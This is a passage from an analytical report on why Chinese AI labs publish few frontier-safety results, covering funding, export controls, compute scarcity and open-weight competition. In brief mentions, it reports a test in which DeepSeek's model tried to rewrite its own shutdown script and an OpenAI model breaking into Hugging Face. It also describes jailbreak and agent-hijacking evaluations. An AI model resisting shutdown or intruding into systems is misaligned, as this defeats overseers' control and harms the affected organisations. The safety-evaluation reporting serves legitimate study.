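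Western labs seem to have found such promises a burden. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line, and some cited competitors as a reason.

But the richer labs' retreat shows that a company can loosen its own framework when the rules become inconvenient. The index found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. A poor lab could publish a vague framework and revise it later, as richer labs have done. It could also copy DeepSeek's rules, under which a lab that trails the field would rarely have to go beyond ordinary safety checks.

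Fear of burdensome obligations is more like fear of being overtaken than a lack of money, because a rich lab in a close race has the same reason not to commit to a safety threshold in writing.

The reply is weakest for test results that a lab already has. Publishing them doesn't oblige the lab to test its next model, although customers may come to expect it. But the results may be embarrassing. When Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model without the company's filters, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time, according to ChinaTechNews. A lab with a similar result could have a strong reason not to publish it, however much money the lab has.

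## Export controls and the rationing of compute

A lab that can pay for safety tests may still not have enough chips to run them. American export controls have limited which chips Chinese companies can buy since October 2022, and a shortage of chips makes safety work harder even at a company with billions in the bank. Scarce compute is therefore a stronger explanation than scarce money, especially for the largest companies. But it applies mainly to large safety experiments, and the tests most obviously missing from Chinese releases need few chips.

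### What Chinese labs could buy or rent

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The purchase estimates below come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which draws mostly on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and models.

| Period | Main Nvidia chips that China could legally buy | Estimated purchases |
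|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100, as sold worldwide | 198,000 chips (62,000 H100-equivalents) |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,500 chips (155,000) |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million chips (224,000) |

The first controls, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department, restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. They changed little, because Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Training chips became much harder to get in October 2023, when BIS tightened the limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 sold elsewhere, but it reads its memory very quickly, which suits inference, the work of answering users. Chinese labs could now legally buy plenty of chips for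 inference but few good ones for training.

Since 2025 Beijing has added to the shortage. Washington required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy it. Late that year Washington approved exports of the much more powerful H200. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tight controls, estimated that H200s would let Chinese labs build training clusters as capable as American ones for 50% more money. The newsletter AI Central reported that Chinese customs officers had been ordered to block H200s. In April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that Chinese officials told labs to use domestic chips for inference while they considered allowing H200s for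 advanced research.

Labs have also obtained chips through smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of China's compute. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one scaled up from cases that prosecutors and journalists had uncovered and the other based on the number of sellers in China and their likely sales, so much of the total is extrapolation. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million in total, but trade statistics suggest a much larger flow. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate that servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much.

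Renting chips abroad was mostly legal until recently, and it may have been the largest source of compute. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the amount rented is about 1 million H100-equivalents, much of it in South-East Asia. In late May 2026 BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through overseas subsidiaries, according to Datenna's *Hunter-Gatherer* (2026). In November it targeted rental, and its stated aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls (BIS, 2026).

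Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. The limit, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives in BIS's own unit, is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. MiniMax, which rents from Singaporean as well as Chinese suppliers,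 could soon be affected. But the rule came two months after SemiAnalysis closed its count of safety results, so it can't explain the gap in that count.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips supply another 904,000 H100-equivalents, more than three quarters of them from Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output at roughly 4% of Nvidia's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also gives a figure of about 4% for 2026, even on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make.

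Huawei's chips are also harder to use. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers find Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and others to adapt their training code. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

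### How large the gap is

Estimates of the compute gap depend on what they count. ChinaTalk added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic chips and overseas rentals. A separate ChinaTalk estimate worked backwards from the compute China would need to train and serve its models, and got nearly the same total. According to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, Epoch AI's latest estimate uses customs records, since factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted chips without adjusting for their quality. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) forecast how much new compute each country would acquire in 2026.

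| Source | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), against 20 million made worldwide |
| 何, on Epoch AI's estimate | October 2026 | Since 2022 the US has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10% |
| CSIS | Projection for the end of 2025 | 14.3 million chips in the US, 4.6 million in China |
| IFP | October 2025, for 2026 | The US acquires 31 times as much as China if no chips get through, 11 to 12 times as much with smuggling |

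The first two results are closer than they seem, because ChinaTalk's total of 14% of world compute includes rented chips. Without them it falls to about 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure. The CSIS ratio of about three to one is low because CSIS counts an H20 as equal to the best chip in an American data centre. The best current estimate is a national gap of about sevenfold. Dan Wang gives the same figure in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and adds that access to compute is one reason Chinese researchers move to the United States. The gap is also growing, with the United States accounting for 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

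The compute gap between individual American and Chinese labs can be much wider than the gap between the two countries, because China divides a smaller total among dozens of developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### Serving users, training and research

A lab uses its chips mainly to serve users, train its next model and run experiments. Users leave if the service is slow. Training the next model ties up thousands of chips for weeks and usually has a launch date. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs that help researchers choose methods and data. Epoch AI finds that experiments take most of the compute spending at AI labs, and that Zhipu and MiniMax also spend much more on them than on final training runs. Safety research mostly competes with these experiments for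 chips. No customers are waiting for either, so managers can postpone both when demand rises.

In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the AGI-Next summit in Beijing that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He said OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts of it into next-generation research, while in China "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took up the vast majority of the compute.

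Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said at the same summit that the gap with the United States might be widening, because American companies had stronger models that they had not released. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said Chinese teams were expert at getting as much as possible out of very few chips. But Yao also said they were unwilling to take risks on a new paradigm, which more chips wouldn't necessarily fix. None of these remarks, as eWeek reports them, was about safety.

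The gap in research compute can be much wider than the gap in total compute, which could help explain a 100-fold gap for a company like Alibaba even if the national gap is about sevenfold. Suppose a Chinese lab uses 80 of its 100 chips to serve users, while an American lab uses 500 of its 1,000. The American lab has ten times as many chips but 25 times as many left for training and research.

Serving customers accounted for only about 3% of Zhipu's compute spending in the first half of 2025. Zhipu was short of compute because its rivals used so much more for training. Alibaba, by contrast, also needed compute to serve its many users.

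### What a scarce chip-hour costs

If a lab can rent as many chips as it wants at $2 an hour, a safety test costs it $2 for each chip-hour, since it can replace every hour the test uses. If it can't get more chips, the test costs whatever the displaced work was worth:

cost of a test = chip-hours used × value of the best alternative use

DeepSeek's published figures for one day in early 2025 give an idea of what a chip-hour is worth. Its theoretical revenue was $12.90 per chip-hour, so taking an hour from paying customers to run a test could cost up to about six times the $2 rental price. This is an upper limit, because actual revenue was much lower and a test displaces a sale only when customers would otherwise use the chip. An hour is worth less at night, when demand falls.

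A lab with more cash must still ration compute if there are no more chips to buy. Scarce compute is therefore a stronger explanation for low safety spending than lack of money, because it can apply to the giants as well as the start-ups, and could still apply to Zhipu and MiniMax after they had raised billions.

One weakness of the scarce-compute explanation is that labs can rent chips within China. If a lab could get all the chips it needed at the prices Alibaba charged after its March 2026 increases, the shortage would only raise its bill somewhat, and the constraint would again be money. Those prices may understate the shortage, though, if cloud companies ration their best chips or keep them for their own models.

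Scarcity also limits every other use of the chips, so safety's share of compute falls only if managers protect those other uses first. Lin's account suggests that Alibaba protected daily demand, which would have left safety and next-generation research to share the rest. Whether safety got a fair share of that depended on how much managers valued it.

### How much compute safety work needs

DeepSeek-R1's training run provides a rough baseline for judging how much compute an evaluation uses. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, it performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run would have taken about 2.8 million chip-hours.

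Now suppose DeepSeek ran a fairly thorough set of dangerous-capability evaluations on the finished model:

| Test | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| 20,000 questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, 10 attempts each, 5,000 tokens per attempt | 1 billion |
| 300 hacking tasks for an AI agent, 20 attempts each, 2 million tokens per attempt | 12 billion |
| 100,000 conversations that try to bypass the model's safeguards, 20,000 tokens each | 2 billion |
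| Total | 15 billion |

DeepSeek's servers processed about 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour on the day for which it reported figures. Tests run less efficiently than a busy public service, so this estimate assumes a tenth of that speed. The whole set of tests then takes about 8,400 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the training run. It costs about $17,000 at the rental price and $108,000 at DeepSeek's theoretical revenue per chip-hour. Running the set on five successive versions of the model would take 1.5% of the training compute.

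Long agent tasks could change this. If each hacking attempt used 100 million tokens instead of 2 million, as a team of agents working for days might, those tasks alone would take about 340,000 chip-hours, or 12% of the training run. But a lab could start with fewer attempts or shorter tasks, and most Chinese releases have no published results even from simple question sets.

Other kinds of safety work differ in how much compute they need. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and behave as intended, often by having it write many answers and rewarding the good ones. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, sometimes by training a second, simpler network to break the model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as a concept or a type of code. The most demanding work is on models still in training. For example, researchers may have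 to train several models in different ways and compare them to find out whether a training method makes a model more deceptive.

The next table gives illustrative figures for a model of R1's size, using the same assumptions about chip speed.

| Safety work | Chip-hours | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation set above, run once | 8,400 | 0.3% |
| Safety training on 20 billion tokens of the model's own answers | 14,000 | 0.5% |
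| Interpretability: a million features in one of the model's 61 layers, from 10 billion tokens of text | 1,100 | 0.04% |
| The same for every layer | 37,000 | 1.3% |
| Five training methods compared on models a tenth the size, each with a tenth of the data | 140,000 | 5% |
| One repeat of the full training run with a different method | 2.8 million | 100% |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of several, and research projects usually need more than one attempt. But the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of more than 300. A lab with few training chips has a good reason not to repeat a full training run to study deception, but a much weaker reason to skip the kind of evaluations whose published results SemiAnalysis counted.

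Kinds of safety work also differ in the chips they need. An evaluation is inference, so a lab can run it on H20s or Huawei chips and leave its best Nvidia chips for training. The H20s and Huawei chips also serve users, so this helps less at a company as short of compute as Alibaba, but most tests can wait until demand falls at night. Training experiments and much interpretability work are harder to move, because the software for them runs best on Nvidia chips.

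The new rental rule also leaves room for evaluations. One per cent of Zhipu's spending on research compute in early 2025 would have rented about 190 chips, well below the limit of about 760 H100s at an overseas data centre. That limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so other customers could use it up first.

### Hundreds of models from labs short of compute

The nine developers released 857 models in less than six years, an average of one every few weeks for each developer. A lab that releases models that often appears to have some chips to spare.

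One reply is that many of these models are by-products that take little compute to make. A copy of a model with its numbers rounded to save memory needs little or no new training. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's answers, also takes little compute. DeepSeek distilled R1 into four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. With that much text, training all four would take about 900 chip-hours, and having R1 write the answers would take about 2,200 more. Even 800 models made this way would need less than a quarter of the compute that went into R1.

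The reply is right that a long list of releases doesn't prove that a lab has plenty of compute. But the same arithmetic suggests that a lab could spare the compute for evaluations, since the evaluation set takes less than three times as much as the four distilled models together. A lab could also test its strongest model in full and run shorter checks on the rest, because a small model distilled from R1 is unlikely to be more dangerous than R1.

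Developers train some small models from scratch rather than as by-products. Training one with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 440,000 chip-hours, roughly 50 times as much as the evaluation set. They do so because small models run on cheap hardware and, unlike a biology evaluation, attract users. A lab that trains one has enough chips for the evaluations but expects a better return from using them elsewhere.

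## Open-weight competition and the return on safeguards

Chinese labs use scarce compute to train models, many of which anyone can then download for free. This lowers the return on some safeguards, which partly supports the economic explanation for low safety spending, but open release also makes testing beforehand more valuable.

### Why labs give their models away

One attraction of open weights for a lab with few chips is that other companies pay to run its model. An American cloud company can buy Nvidia's best chips more easily than a start-up in Beijing can, and it may reach customers the start-up never could. Stanford HAI notes that DeepSeek and Zhipu have no large cloud business of their own and work with other providers instead. By March 2025, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had reportedly installed their own versions of DeepSeek's models.

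Openness also builds a reputation, because researchers anywhere can check how good the model is. That matters most to a little-known lab, and it helps with hiring. In the July 2024 interview where he defended DeepSeek's prices, Liang Wenfeng said that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that open release gives a company cultural appeal.

Labs also hope that free users will later pay for something else. Alibaba has the clearest way to earn money from them, since companies that build on Qwen may rent Alibaba's cloud services. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open models also spread AI cheaply through Chinese factories and logistics networks. That helps Chinese industry more than the lab that paid for the training.

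Some labs had little choice but to open their models, because a closed model is hard to sell once a stronger one is free. Moonshot and StepFun began with closed models and switched to open ones after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the newsletter Interconnects. MiniMax opened its models at about the same time, and Baidu followed in June.

### Who earns the money

Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open model, and it doesn't have to recover the cost of developing it. The developer does:

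break-even price = serving cost per token + (development cost + safety cost) / tokens sold

Suppose a lab spends 500 million yuan developing an open-weight model, sells 500 trillion tokens and pays 1 yuan to serve each million tokens. It must charge 2 yuan per million to break even, while another host with the same serving cost can make a profit at 1.1 yuan. A safety programme costing 73 million yuan, roughly what a lab of Zhipu's size would need for a year, raises the developer's break-even price by 0.15 yuan and doesn't affect the host's. If half the customers leave for other hosts, the developer's break-even price rises to 3 yuan without the safety programme and 3.29 yuan with it.

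Chinese open models now handle much of the AI traffic on platforms that publish figures. OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection, often with several hosts competing to serve the same model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models from all countries processed 78% of its tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models had a 56% share in August on a similar service run by the cloud company Vercel.

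Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of 16 to 22 November were Chinese, and that those six alone processed 53% of all tokens. DeepSeek's most popular model processed 31%. These figures leave out traffic on developers' own APIs, private installations and consumer apps, so they aren't shares of the world market. OpenRouter's customers choose between models every day and probably care more about price than most companies do.

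Closed models still account for nearly three quarters of spending on OpenRouter. If they handle about 22% of the tokens, customers pay roughly ten times as much per token for a closed model as for an open one. Some of the spending on open models also goes to hosts rather than developers.

Developers can recover part of this revenue. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, the largest commercial users only have to credit the model, but Zhipu has gone further. It released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell the model without paying, but later gave GLM-5.3 its own licence. TMTPost's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道* reports that Amazon's cloud began offering GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and sharing the revenue with Zhipu based on usage. Zhipu has similar agreements with other foreign clouds and with Alibaba's.

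Competition from hosts doesn't always destroy a developer's margin. DeepSeek kept its high margin on API sales in 2026 although anyone could download its main models, because a host gets the weights but not DeepSeek's skill at serving them cheaply. Losing revenue to hosts helps explain why open developers earn little for the amount of use their models get, but it doesn't show that they can't pay for safety tests.

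### Why safeguards protect less after release

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests with a second model, watch for suspicious patterns across conversations and close accounts. These safeguards don't carry over when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the general point that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A downloaded model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with modest resources can undo much of that with further training.

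Downloadable models lower the return on safety spending. Suppose a filter costs 10 million yuan a year and blocks 90% of dangerous requests on the lab's servers. If 80% of would-be attackers use a downloaded copy instead, the filter stops only 18% of all dangerous requests, and each blocked request costs five times as much. The people most determined to do harm are also the most likely to switch.

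Hardware requirements slow some attackers down. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But an attacker can rent a server or find a host that doesn't screen requests.

Safeguards may also drive customers away. In summer 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, leading American models refused to help the company's team investigate. In an interview (Grace and Graylin), Graylin said the models' safety systems couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the team ran a Chinese open model on its own machines. For a similar reason, the AI researcher Andrew Ng used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 for a security review. A Chinese lab whose models refused the same requests would have lost these legitimate users.

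Leaving dangerous biology texts out of the training data survives release better than some other safeguards, because the model never learns what the texts contain. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the models still lacked this knowledge after a good deal of further training on the missing material. They could still use dangerous information that someone included in a prompt. The method is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a model that is good at ordinary programming already knows most of what hacking requires.

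### What GLM-5.2's safeguards stopped

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is good evidence of how much protection remains after release. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers without adding filters, as a private user might. It also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose | GLM-5.2 refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
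| 10 tasks that involved building an attack on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser | It never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | It answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| Hijacking an AI agent through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents | None of 31 public attacks worked |

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the user described the task. It refused users who stated a criminal purpose but helped with the technical work of an attack when they didn't state one. It is hard to do much better with refusals alone, since a security researcher and a criminal may make the same request. A company that runs the model itself can at least check who its customers are.

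CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards from its training. Part of the difference on biology may therefore come from closed release rather than more careful training. CAISI didn't test Zhipu's own API, where the results might have been better. It also didn't remove GLM-5.2's refusals, so someone who did would get more help than the tests suggest. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

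Still, Zhipu had clearly put some work into safeguards that users could remove. It had published no results on them or on the model's hacking ability, so outsiders could not tell this from its launch documents. The model resisted hijacking better than the other open models CAISI tested. Paying customers want this safeguard because it protects their own emails and files, and nobody who downloads the model has a reason to remove it. Open release weakens the incentive to protect the public from users much more than the incentive to protect users from other people.

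### Why testing before release is worth more

If a lab finds a dangerous ability in a closed model two months after launch, it can add a filter or withdraw the model. It can do neither with an open model, and people may keep using copies for years. If the ability causes the same amount of harm every month, a test before launch prevents two months of harm from the closed model, but two years of harm from an open model that stays in use for two years. The test costs about the same for either model.

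This is a strong argument for testing open models more thoroughly, but the public gets most of the benefit, so a lab that cares only about revenue still has little reason to do it.

Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 fits the argument quite well. The company introduced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. According to Zhipu figures reproduced by Cornelißen, its score on a test of building working attacks had risen from 24.4 to 54.4 from one version to the next. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

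Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. After the weights were released, only the training would still offer protection. Delaying the weights probably cost Zhipu little, because no other host could sell access to the model in the meantime. A staged release can thus serve both safety and revenue, which makes it hard to tell how much either one motivates a lab.

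GLM-5.4 raises the same doubt. According to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), Zhipu opened the model to all subscribers to its coding service on 23 November. API access was to wait for a safety assessment, and the weights were to follow later in a "responsible" release. The assessment didn't delay sales to subscribers. DeepSeek's December policy also makes the release of the weights of its strongest models depend on a review.

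Beijing may give labs another reason to pause. In October it proposed export controls that would cover running some Chinese models on servers abroad, but not selling access to them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have since completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. These controls concern the transfer of valuable technology, so a lab could comply without testing whether its model helps with biological weapons.

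### OpenAI's open models and other Western releases

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's gpt-oss models to allow more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not pull the weights back once it had published them. OpenAI published the weights in August.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the most unusual test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Because users could retrain gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it first. It trained one version to do as well as possible on tasks related to biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another to solve hacking challenges. Both still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk threshold. Gpt-oss might have let people do slightly more in biology than existing open models did, but Wallace and colleagues judged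 that it didn't advance the frontier much.

This kind of test costs more than running a set of questions because it involves training as well as inference. So the claim that an open model costs no more to test than a closed one holds for basic evaluations but not for the most informative ones. Labs short of training chips, such as Zhipu and Moonshot, would find OpenAI's approach harder to copy.

If every developer may release a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the best open model already available, these small increases in danger can add up to a large one. A fast-moving open market makes this worse, since each Chinese release raises the baseline for the next lab, Chinese or Western.

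Other Western developers have not generally matched OpenAI. Google ran a narrower test on its open Gemma 3 models in March 2025, checking whether their scientific ability could help someone make harmful substances. Mistral released an open flagship model, Mistral Large 3, in December 2025 and got a failing safety grade in 2026, as did DeepSeek and xAI. Mistral had raised €1.7 billion three months before the release and can buy Nvidia's best chips, so its weak record is evidence that open release can go with little safety work even without a Chinese price war or export controls. However, one company's record isn't enough to establish that openness is the cause.

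### Openness and disclosure within China

ByteDance, by contrast, keeps its main models closed, so its filters keep working and other hosts can't undercut it with its own flagship. It publishes the weights of selected components and competes mainly through its apps and the scale of their use, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. It is also rich. If open release were the main reason Chinese labs neglect frontier safety, ByteDance should be well ahead of the others.

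Open release doesn't seem to discourage labs from publishing safety results. The strongest assessment in SemiAnalysis's count came with an open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Open developers had also published some safety results earlier. Stanford HAI's comparison of four open model families from 2025 lists a section on safety evaluations in Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, and a 12-page safety report that DeepSeek published some time after releasing R1. It lists nothing similar for Alibaba's Qwen3 or Zhipu's GLM-4.5. Open release may even encourage disclosure a little, since labs usually publish a technical report with the weights and can easily add a safety section.

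ByteDance alone is a weak basis for comparison because it is only one closed company and differs from the start-ups in much besides openness. Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Baidu would make a better test because each sold closed models before it began releasing weights, so its safety results could be counted before and after the switch. A rise could simply reflect the spread of dangerous-capability testing since 2025, so a fall would be stronger evidence of an effect.

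## DeepSeek, a lab paid for by a hedge fund

DeepSeek offers a way to test whether low earnings explain the shortage of frontier-safety work. Until June 2026 it had no outside investors, and its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, so its budget was not tied to its margin on model sales. If thin margins stop Chinese labs from testing for severe risks, DeepSeek should have done more of this testing than Zhipu or MiniMax, which depended on investors to cover their losses.

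As far as outsiders can tell, DeepSeek's hedge fund money did not lead it to spend more on safety. That is strong evidence against the claim that Chinese labs can't afford safety work. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they lack the compute for it, because the hedge fund's money could not buy the chips that American export controls had blocked.

### What High-Flyer could afford

High-Flyer is private, so outsiders can only estimate its income. Zhiyan Consulting (2025), a Chinese market research firm, put each of its two fund management companies in the 10-billion-yuan class, which implies at least 20 billion yuan under management. Hedge funds commonly charge a yearly fee on the money they manage and keep a share of any gains:

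income = assets × (yearly fee + share of gains × return)

A manager charging a 1% fee and 20% of gains would earn 800 million yuan a year on 20 billion yuan if its funds returned 15%, and 200 million if they made no gains. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan and that its funds had returned about 57% on average in 2025. At the same rates, it would have earned roughly 8.7 billion yuan that year.

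DeepSeek needed far less. Its net loss in 2025 was 935 million yuan and its sales were perhaps 50 to 100 million, so it spent about 1 billion yuan in total. Zhipu, with no hedge fund behind it, spent three times as much on research alone. (The comparison may flatter DeepSeek's thrift. If High-Flyer bought some of the chips and let DeepSeek use them, part of the cost would appear in High-Flyer's accounts instead.)

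DeepSeek had a rich patron but a fairly small budget. The illustrative safety programme for a start-up of Zhipu's size, at 73 million yuan a year, would have cost about 7% of DeepSeek's 2025 spending, enough for managers to notice, but only about 0.8% of High-Flyer's estimated income that year. In a mediocre year for the fund, it would cost closer to 9% of the fund's income, and trading income can disappear. But Liang decided how much of that income went to DeepSeek, and he could have added a safety team without asking anyone else for money.

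### Liang on money, chips and profit

In the July 2024 interview in which he defended DeepSeek's prices, Liang said money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He also said DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds in the short term.

High-Flyer had bought chips early, for its trading research as well as for AI. A 2024 paper by High-Flyer and DeepSeek engineers describes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, which Chinese companies could buy freely until October 2022. Together they match the arithmetic speed of about 3,100 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, which have slower links between chips than H100s. DeepSeek was very well supplied with compute for a Chinese start-up, but had much less than the American labs it wanted to catch.

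By 2026 Liang was speaking to investors, and he still put profit second. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said Liang told an online meeting in May that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

That remark is second-hand, and a founder describing his strategy to investors has no particular reason to mention biology evaluations. Taken at face value, though, it explains a small share of spending on safety better than DeepSeek's finances do. A lab that cares only about intelligence will spend extra money on intelligence. It might still fund some safety work, since a very capable model is hard to use if people can't control it, but it has less reason to fund tests for chemical or biological misuse, which don't make a model more intelligent.

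### The safety record, model by model

DeepSeek describes its engineering in unusual detail but has published much less about what its models might help people do. The table covers its main releases and leaves out outside tests, except the one DeepSeek paid for.

| Model | Released | Safety results at launch | Safety results later |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | A score for judging which of two answers is safer | Tests in a *Nature* paper, September 2025 |
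| R1 | January 2025 | None | Tests in the same *Nature* paper |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | None | None |
| V4-Pro, first version | April 2026 | None | Used as a comparison in Concordia AI's report |
| V4-Pro, version 0813 | August 2026 | None | Concordia AI's report, November 2026 |

V3 had the best documentation at launch, but its only safety score measured how well V3 judged other models' answers. The score came from a public test of AI judges and was unrelated to biological weapons or hacking.

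The *Nature* paper contained much more about safety. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models. DeepSeek's researchers tested R1 and V3 with public question sets and their own methods, and found that open models were particularly vulnerable to attack. They rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with DeepSeek's filters. Most of the questions concerned discrimination, crime and other harmful content, so the tests mostly measured content safety, with some overlap with misuse.

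The results appeared about eight months after R1, when many people had already downloaded it. According to *Nature*'s own news report, DeepSeek added details on safety and training data in response to reviewers. The company had no new source of money in those months, but it was able to supply the information when asked.

DeepSeek was candid about other subjects in the same exercise. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which draws on the paper's supplementary files, quotes DeepSeek's admission that some of V3's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. This was awkward to admit when American companies were accusing Chinese ones of copying. It suggests that DeepSeek's silence on severe risks was not just a general habit of secrecy.

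With V4, DeepSeek went back to reporting on capability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4-Pro with open and closed rivals on knowledge, reasoning and coding, and finds it the best open model on general knowledge. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) announced that a smaller model had set a new record for open models on cybersecurity tasks. DeepSeek presented this result as a selling point. A safety team could have used it to start a dangerous-capability evaluation, since a model that is better at finding security flaws may also be more useful to an attacker. DeepSeek had already paid for at least part of the measurement such an evaluation needs, but still had to assess what the score meant for misuse.

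DeepSeek may also have done more safety work than it published. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) cites a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had assessed its models' risks to public safety and social stability but had not published the results. Nobody outside the company knows what the assessment covered, and "social stability" in China can easily mean political content. The article adds that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep such information confidential. If that is why DeepSeek didn't publish the results, its public record understates its safety work for a reason that has little to do with money.

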